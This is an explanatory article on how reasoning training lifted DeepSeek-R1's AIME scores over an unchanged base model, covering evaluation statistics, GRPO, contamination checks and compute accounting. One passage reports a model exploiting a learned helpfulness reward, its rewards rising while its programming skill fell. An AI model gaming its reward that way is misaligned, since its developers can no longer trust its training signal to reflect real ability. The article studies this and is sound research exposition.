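# Competition mathematics gains from reasoning training on an unchanged pretrained model

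## The exam, the scores and the way training compute is counted

In 2024 and 2025, large language models gained tens of percentage points on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for American school students. In the best-documented cases, the developers did not change pretraining, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. They only added further training after it.

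### The exam and its entrants

The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds and a computer can mark the exam by comparing numbers. Each correct answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong answers and no credit for partial work. The questions cover algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and combinatorics, and they get harder towards the end.

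The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as the middle of three stages of competition. The first stage consists of two easier contests, the AMC 10 and the AMC 12. According to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, the AMC 10 is a 75-minute paper of 25 multiple-choice questions. At least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers are invited to the AIME. The final stage consists of the USA Mathematical Olympiad and its junior version, where students write proofs for six problems in nine hours over two days. For 2026 the MAA invited about 600 AIME students to the olympiads, roughly the top 11% of participants, according to its notice *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*.

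Through 2026, the MAA set two papers a year, the AIME I and the AIME II, an alternate for students who could not make the main date. A student may sit only one, but researchers give models both, so "AIME 2024" in a model's results normally means 30 questions. The MAA is dropping the alternate paper from 2027, which will halve the number of new questions each year.

The exam is hard even for its entrants, who are already a selected group. In 2024 the mean score was 5.89 out of 15 on the first paper and 5.45 on the second, or 37.8% overall. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the main paper on one of the models whose scores jumped, gives the same human average. In 2025 the mean was about 6.2 out of 15, or 41%. The top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% that year, according to Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) in *MathArena*,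 a project that tests models on new competitions as they appear.

Some of the gap between people and models comes from human carelessness. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* gives the example of a counting problem whose answer is 117. The models got it right, but students who counted the point (0, 0) twice got 118, a mistake common enough that students commiserated about it in a forum thread.

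### Base models and what comes after them

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast text collection. The resulting model is the base model, and all later training is post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward signal is used to make the better ones more likely.

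In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes complete solutions, called rollouts, to mathematics problems. A program compares the final number in each rollout with the known answer and gives a reward if they match. This is simpler than the reward often used for chat assistants, which comes from a second model that predicts human preferences.

A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model o1, reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one fails. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought, and the tokens it writes before its final answer are called thinking tokens. Each extra token adds to test-time compute, the computation used when the model answers.

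### Three ways to score the same answers

A model with some randomness in its output gives different answers to the same question on different attempts. There are three common ways to turn these attempts into a score.

Pass@1 is the average share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. Despite the name, it usually rests on many attempts: DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 solutions for each AIME question and averaged over them. Majority vote, or cons@k, submits the commonest answer among k attempts. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the standard way to estimate it: sample n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

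$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The formula is applied to each question, and the results are averaged.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions. On question A, four attempts are right and the wrong ones give different numbers. On question B, one attempt is right and five give the same wrong number.

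| Measure | Question A | Question B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Majority vote of 10 | right | wrong | 50% |
| Pass@2 | 67% | 20% | 43% |
| Pass@10 | solved | solved | 100% |

The same twenty answers yield anything from 25% to 100%, depending on how they are scored. Real models also show such gaps. The small model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scored about 28% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 57% at pass@8, and o1 went from 74% at pass@1 to 83% with a majority vote of 64. Comparing one model's majority vote with another's pass@1 therefore exaggerates the difference between them. Nobody could use pass@k to sit the exam, because picking out the one correct attempt requires the answer key, but it is useful for showing which questions a model can solve at all.

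### How much luck there is in thirty questions

The exam has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of chance variation in scores. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently across attempts. Data noise arises because the examiners could have set 30 other questions of the same kind. Averaging over many attempts reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

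Prediction noise is large when a score comes from a single run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reported variation of 5 to 15 points on AIME 2024. (They call this a standard deviation, but a score based on 30 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the upper figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs.) Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging over at least ten runs. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of one family of post-training methods, a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

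For the luck of the questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an exam as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

At 75% on 30 questions, the standard error is 7.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 90%. How much averaging over repeated attempts reduces this error depends on the model. If it always solves some questions and never solves the others, repeated attempts change nothing, and all 8 points come from the choice of questions. If its chances of solving each question are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Miller calculates that unlimited attempts would cut the variance by two thirds. The average score would then be 50%, and on 30 questions the standard error would fall from 9 points to 5.

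Judging the jumps of 2024 and 2025 requires the error on the difference between two scores. If one model scores 35% and another 75%, and they are treated as having sat separate exams, the difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so the 40-point gap is more than three times its error. Both models actually sit the same paper, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels out and the error is smaller still. A 40-point gap is therefore reliable, while a one-point gap is less than a third of a question and means nothing. Gaps of around ten points are harder to interpret, because they amount to three questions, which can easily go the other way in another year.

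Published error bars can be too narrow. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5 an average of 91% over four competitions, plus or minus 2.4 points. They calculate that margin by treating the model's four answers to each question as independent trials, which Miller warns against. If they counted each of the 130 questions once, the interval could be up to twice as wide.

A model's score may also be inflated because it met the questions in training, since AIME papers and their solutions circulate online. Balunovic and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to estimate how the difficulty had changed. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than the human results would predict, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. Eight of the 30 questions from 2025, mostly easier ones, also closely resembled problems already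 online. Inflation of 10 to 20 points would account for a quarter to half of a 40-point gain if it affected only the higher-scoring model, so it matters whether both models had the same exposure.

### Counting the compute

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. The common rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model uses each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

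$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the starting model in the next section, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

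The 6-FLOP rule omits a term that grows with the length of the text in the model's context. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this term. For a conventional model with an internal width of 4,096, the 2020 formula implies that the term adds about 2% to the rule's count at a length of 1,024 tokens. It adds about two thirds at 32,768 tokens, the cap that DeepSeek-AI put on R1's answers in its tests. The rule therefore works well for ordinary pretraining but can undercount training on very long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the rollouts, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, before any training on them begins.

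Developers often publish GPU-hours instead, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for an hour. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes how to estimate compute both ways. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues convert GPU time to FLOP by multiplying the training time by the number of processors, their peak speed and a utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. They suggest 30% for language models. At that rate, a processor with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At 10%, it performs a third as many for the same price.

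Processors can sit idle during reinforcement learning for several reasons. The model generates rollouts one token at a time, and the longest solution in a batch can delay the rest. In DeepSeek-AI's system, the software loads the model to generate rollouts, clears it from the processors' memory, then loads and clears the models that score the results before the training step. Checks such as running a program to test its output are also slow, though DeepSeek-AI schedules them to overlap with other work. A reinforcement-learning stage can therefore take up a larger share of a project's GPU-hours than of its FLOP, so a comparison with pretraining has to use the same unit for both.

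### Curves and fixed bases

A curve of score against training compute has one point for each model, with training FLOP on the horizontal axis and exam score on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. Such curves are popular because compute has been a good guide to performance. In the AXRP podcast interview *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Epoch AI's director called the scale of models one of the best predictors available and training compute the best way to quantify it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so anyone with a fitted curve can also use it to forecast scores by date.

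Post-training for reasoning breaks this pattern. If the added stage uses little compute compared with pretraining, the new model scores far higher than its predecessor with about the same total compute. The jump can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same rise in score. Scores are also capped at 100%, and GPT-5's 95.0% on AIME 2025 was only a question and a half short of that. OpenAI published a different kind of curve for o1, which shows AIME accuracy rising with the logarithm of compute, but its training axis measures the compute used for reinforcement learning on a single model.

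Two models on an ordinary curve may differ in size, design, training text and post-training, which makes it hard to tell what raised the score. A fixed-base comparison uses two models built on the same base model. Their pretraining text and pretraining compute are identical, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. Any exam questions that slipped into the pretraining text were there for both models, although post-training might still make one better at recalling them.

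Two models trained from the same base can still differ in other ways. One may have learned from better worked examples, or may write many times more tokens before it answers, in which case part of its gain comes from test-time compute. The comparison also depends on evidence that the base is the same. DeepSeek-AI states that it built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek-V3, so pretraining cannot account for the gap between R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024 and V3's 39.2%. OpenAI did not name a base model when it announced o1.

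## From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models and describes their training in unusual detail. Its reasoning model R1 is therefore the best-documented case of a large AIME gain on an unchanged base. The company built three models on DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a chat model that answers without a long chain of thought. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model. R1, released in January 2025, was trained with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning.

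DeepSeek-AI described R1-Zero and R1 in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and then in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added technical details in reply to the referees, including the kinds of data it had trained on.

### How GRPO works

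DeepSeek-AI trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its own researchers had proposed in 2024. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model writes 16 rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it does not.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage.
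4. The training step adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the G rollouts in a group earn the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The four pushes up and the twelve pushes down cancel out exactly. A correct answer earns a stronger push when it is rare in its group:

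| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that is already a decent guesser, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct rollout only 15% of the time. At one in 20, the figure is 56%. At 15.6%, V3-Base's average on AIME 2024, it is 93%, although an average can hide questions that the model never solves.

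The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to increase:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

Here ρ is the current model's probability of writing the rollout, divided by the probability at the time it was written. The two can differ because DeepSeek-AI generates 8,192 rollouts at once and splits them into 16 batches, so the model has changed by the time it trains on the later ones. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing ρ further once it has moved more than ε in the desired direction, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI periodically replaces that copy with the latest version, so the model can still move far from where it started over thousands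 of steps.

GRPO's main advantage is that it saves computation. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. Such predictions are difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later retract what it has just written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek-AI compared the two methods using a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems that are mostly easier than the AIME's. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO once the researchers tuned one parameter. The gain on the AIME therefore probably does not depend on GRPO.

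In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified two biases in GRPO. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. With 16 rollouts per question, the absolute values of the advantages for a question with one correct rollout add up to about half the total for a question with eight. Without the division, they would add up to about a quarter.

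The other bias arises because GRPO, as first published, divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, so training can lengthen wrong answers without improving their reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's formula for R1 omits this division, so it is unclear how much the length bias affected R1-Zero.

### The R1-Zero run

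DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. The mathematics set has 26,000 problems, from regional contests to international olympiads, with numbers, expressions or equations as answers. DeepSeek-AI left out proofs because they are hard to check for correctness. It instructed the model to reason first and then answer, but gave no advice on how to solve the problems. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the prescribed markers. When all 16 rollouts do so, this format reward is the same for each and does not affect the advantages.

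DeepSeek-AI decided against using a neural network to judge the solutions, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses over a long training run. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit. DeepSeek-AI later saw a model exploit a network trained to score helpfulness, with the rewards rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model generated about 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million in total. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from fewer than 5 of the 30 questions to more than 23. With a majority vote, it reached 86.7%, or 26 questions.

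The January 2025 version of the preprint reported 71.0% for pass@1 and the same majority-vote score. Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the seven-point difference in pass@1, because DeepSeek-AI made at least 16 attempts at each question, which reduces the standard error from this source to two points or less. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and two programming tests are identical in the early and late versions, so the change on the AIME probably comes from how DeepSeek-AI ran the test and not from further training.

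R1-Zero's score rose unevenly. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward, so a tight limit trains the model to finish early, even on questions that need more work. Part of the gain came from raising the limit, not just from more training.

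The gain was also largest on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five levels, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

DeepSeek-AI also reports that the model used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as training progressed. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and surged after about step 8,000, which DeepSeek-AI interprets as the model learning a new form of reflection at a specific stage. However, the surge roughly coincides with the doubling of the length limit, so longer solutions may explain some of it.

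Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base also reflected in this way before any reinforcement learning. Given 500 MATH questions, it wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its solutions with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without, so the exam score is better evidence of improvement than the style of the reasoning.

### The extra stages of R1

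R1-Zero was awkward to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI designed R1's training to fix this. It tested the model after each of the four stages:

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on thousands of long worked solutions | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned afresh on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
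| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions and general requests | 79.8% |

DeepSeek-AI started with R1-Zero's own solutions to make the worked examples for the first stage. It kept the correct and readable ones, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the results. The model trained on these examples scored almost 19 points below R1-Zero on the AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning, which also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, recovered most of the loss.

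For the third stage, the Dev2 model wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek-AI kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and trained the original base model on both sets. The resulting Dev3 model had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored 78.1%, matching R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI needed reinforcement learning to produce the good solutions, but a fresh copy of V3-Base could then reach the same exam score by imitating them.

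The last stage added 1.7 points on the AIME, or half a question. It mainly improved general helpfulness. On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to users' requests, the score rose from 75.6% to 92.3%.

Together, the extra stages did not make R1 clearly better than R1-Zero at contest mathematics. R1 scores 1.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.3 points lower on the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad (CNMO). R1-Zero already had the large gain in mathematics, and the later stages made the model usable as a product.

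### Which score counts as "before"

The size of the gain depends on which model is used as the baseline. R1-Zero's training curve starts at the base model's 15.6%, while the finished chat model, V3, scores 39.2%.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | – | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| CNMO 2024 | – | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
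| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

R1 scored 64 points higher on the AIME than the base model and 41 points higher than V3. The first figure overstates the gain from reasoning training, and the second understates it.

A base model is trained to continue text, so when given a question it may add to the question or write another one instead of answering. Liu and colleagues gave six base models mathematics questions with no instructions, and V3-Base answered least often. It answered more often when they used R1-Zero's instructions. The 15.6% may therefore include failures to give a proper answer as well as failures to solve the problem. Some of the rise that followed came from the model learning to give proper answers, which ordinary post-training would also have taught it.

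V3 does answer questions properly, but it had already been trained on examples made with the help of a reasoning model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-AI used an internal version of R1 to help create V3's training examples in mathematics, programming and logic. R1's solutions were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek-AI trained specialist models to combine R1's reflection and checking with a more concise style, and used them to write the examples. V3 was then also trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, partly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It is a "non-reasoning" model only in the sense that it does not write a long chain of thought before answering.

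Epoch AI gives this as a reason the step from V3 to R1 is hard to interpret. The internal R1 was built on DeepSeek-V2.5, an older model, so an early R1 influenced V3, which then helped with the training examples for the final R1. Epoch AI also notes that R1's own training included supervised fine-tuning, which might not count as reasoning training.

DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the specialists' reasoning examples on V2.5, not on V3. Training V2.5 on these examples instead of short worked solutions raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and roughly doubled its average answer length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. There is no such comparison for the AIME, but V3 scored 39.2% on it, far above other chat models of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B both scored 23.3%, and V2.5 scored 16.7%. DeepSeek-AI attributes V3's lead in mathematics to what it learned from R1.

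Without those examples, V3 would probably have scored below 39.2%. The 41-point gap therefore understates what reasoning training adds to a conventional chat model on this base, and the 64-point gap probably overstates it. Even the smaller gap amounts to 12 of the 30 questions.

DeepSeek-AI also tested the models under different length limits, allowing V3 at most 8,192 tokens per answer and R1 up to 32,768. The lower limit probably had little effect on V3's score, since the model's answers are meant to be concise, but it may have cut off a few long attempts at the hardest questions.

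Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base is the cleaner way to find the cause of the gain. R1-Zero was not trained on worked examples after pretraining, so the two models differ only in reinforcement learning and the longer answers that came with it. R1 and V3 are both finished products, so they are the better pair for judging what a user gained.

### Tuning to the exam and memorising it

DeepSeek-AI used the AIME as its main validation set, the test it used to judge progress during development. It first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not improve, so it moved to larger ones. Choosing this way can favour whatever happens to suit the exam, so the final AIME score is not an independent measurement.

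The effect is probably small next to a gain of 40 points or more. Suppose DeepSeek-AI had also chosen the final version of R1-Zero by taking the highest AIME score among 20 equally good versions. With 16 attempts at each question, luck moves a score by about two points, so the highest of the 20 scores would be about four points too high. Testing that version again with new attempts would remove most of the error, but only a different exam can test whether the training settings suited these 30 questions in particular.

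Memorisation is the more serious worry. V3-Base's pretraining text runs up to July 2024, several months after AIME 2024, so it could have included the questions and their solutions. To prevent this, DeepSeek-AI deleted any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. It removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It applied the same filter to the problems used in post-training, which came only from competitions held before 2023.

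DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrased questions. It would usually miss translations too, and much of V3-Base's pretraining text is Chinese. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the study, lists opaque training data and poor reproducibility among the study's faults. Anyone can test R1 on a new exam because its weights are public, but nobody outside the company can check which problems it trained on.

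Exams held after V3-Base's pretraining text ends provide the better evidence. DeepSeek-AI tested its models on the AMC 12 of November 2024 and on one of the two 15-question papers of the AIME 2025, a harder exam. The MAA held the AIME 2025 in February 2025, after DeepSeek-AI had released R1.

| | AMC 12, 2024 (out of 150) | AIME 2025 (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 61.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 |
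| V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 |
| o1 | 141.0 | 12.0 |

R1 solved 80% of the 2024 AIME and 75% of the 2025 paper, while V3 solved 39% and 22%. R1's lead therefore grew from 41 points to 53 on a paper that neither model could have seen, whereas a lead that came from recalling leaked questions should have shrunk. With only 15 questions, the 53-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so the growth may be chance, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be. Balunovic and colleagues matched some of the 2025 questions to problems online, but these would mostly have been available to both models, since V3 and R1 share their pretraining text.

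Kambhampati objects more generally that a fixed set of problems can never show whether a model reasons its way to an answer or retrieves it from memory, since the answers may have been in its training data. That remains possible for AIME 2024, but word-for-word recall is much less plausible for AIME 2025. A model could still solve a new question by applying a method it had memorised from similar ones, as many students who sit the exam do.

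### A test on which R1 gained little

The same training did far less for software engineering. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. V3 scored 42.0% and R1-Zero 43.2%, a gain of about one point, compared with 39 points on the AIME. R1 reached 49.2%, seven points above V3. If reinforcement learning had improved the model's abilities generally, its software repair scores should have risen much more.

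DeepSeek-AI says it had not applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because checking a repair means running the software's tests, and the wait slows down training.

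## What R1's reinforcement learning cost beside V3's pretraining

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, but only about 0.5% as much arithmetic. The percentages differ because processors do far less arithmetic per hour while a model is generating text than they do during pretraining. In early 2025, before DeepSeek-AI had published the run's settings, Epoch AI estimated the share at about 20%, which was much too high.

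### The count in GPU-hours

DeepSeek-AI trained all three models on the H800, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the GPU-hours for V3, and the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives them for the reasoning models. Both convert GPU-hours to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

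| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and R1 ran on the same number for roughly 80. R1-Zero's run used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, or 3.6% of V3's total. R1's total should include R1-Zero, because R1's first worked examples started from R1-Zero's solutions. Counted this way, R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours, equal to 5.5% of V3's pretraining and 5.3% of V3's total.

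*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Although the paper calls it compute, the figure is a ratio of GPU-hours, not FLOP.

The reasoning stage used much less compute than pretraining, but it was large for post-training. DeepSeek-AI used 29 times as many GPU-hours to turn V3-Base into R1 as it did to turn the same base into V3 through ordinary post-training.

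### The count in tokens

The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* make it possible to estimate the arithmetic directly. Each token in the run's 5.3 million rollouts took about 10 FLOP per active parameter: 2 for writing it, 2 for scoring it with the reference copy and 6 for the training update. With 37 billion active parameters and an average of 8,000 tokens per rollout, the total is

$$5.3\times10^{6} \times 8{,}000 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 10 \approx 1.6\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

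V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the share is about 0.5%.

The number of active parameters appears in both totals and cancels out, leaving the ratio of tokens, 43 billion to 14.8 trillion, multiplied by 10/6 because each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning. V3's low compute use therefore does not distort the share. Simon Willison, a software developer, points out that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as V3 took, on about the same number of tokens. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama model also needs about ten times as much arithmetic per training token. The same 5.3 million rollouts would have taken about ten times as much compute on it, so the share would still be about 0.5%.

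The average length is the least certain input. DeepSeek-AI published a chart of average length during the run but no overall average. The chart in the January 2025 version covered roughly the first 8,000 steps, and Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from it. If solutions averaged 20,000 tokens after DeepSeek-AI doubled the length limit at step 8,200, the average for the whole run would be about 7,400. ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract visual puzzles, recorded an average of 11,000 tokens for the finished R1-Zero. An average of 8,000 for the whole run is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little high.

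The table shows how the estimate changes with the length of the rollouts and the meaning of a step:

| Assumption | Tokens | FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens per rollout | 21 billion | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.24% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.48% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.96% |
| Every rollout at the length limit | 211 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.4% |
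| 8,000 tokens, but 8,192 rollouts per step | 682 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 7.7% |

The paper defines a step as a single update of the model, on one of the 16 batches of 512 in each round of 8,192 rollouts. The last row instead counts a whole round as one step, a possible misreading. The number of training questions supports the smaller step. DeepSeek-AI reports that the run went through its training questions 1.6 times. At 32 questions per step, that implies a set of about 208,000 questions. Counting a whole round as one step would mean 16 times as many questions per step and a set of 3.3 million, an implausible number of problems with checkable answers.

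The count also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Epoch AI calculates that for V3, attention roughly doubles the compute needed to generate a token once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens. Attention also adds to pretraining compute. Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion FLOP per token for training V3 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 13% more than the 6-FLOP rule gives. Counting attention in both the reinforcement learning and the pretraining leaves the share at 0.5% to 0.6%.

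### Why so many hours held so little arithmetic

An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At that speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could have delivered 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero's estimated 1.6 × 10²² FLOP is 4.4% of this, and V3's pretraining reached 35% utilization by the same measure. (Both figures use the 16-bit peak for simplicity. Much of V3's pretraining used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, so its true utilization was nearer 17%.) The eightfold difference between 4.4% and 35% explains why R1-Zero used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining but only 0.48% as many FLOP.

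Much of the difference comes from how models generate text. In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a processor can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to fetch the parameters again for every new token. It does only a couple of operations with each parameter and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. As Zhao and colleagues explain, multiplying a matrix by a matrix becomes multiplying a matrix by a vector.

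Generating many solutions at once raises total speed because they can share each fetch. DeepSeek-AI does this in its public service, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) relays the company's figure of about 14,800 tokens generated per second on a node of eight H800s. The node also processes 73,700 input tokens per second, but more than half of those are repeated text whose results are already stored. Without them, the input speed is about 4,000 tokens per second per processor according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which is 32,000 per node. The node therefore processes input about twice as fast as it generates output. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a similar ratio on Nvidia's H100 processors, with 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second.

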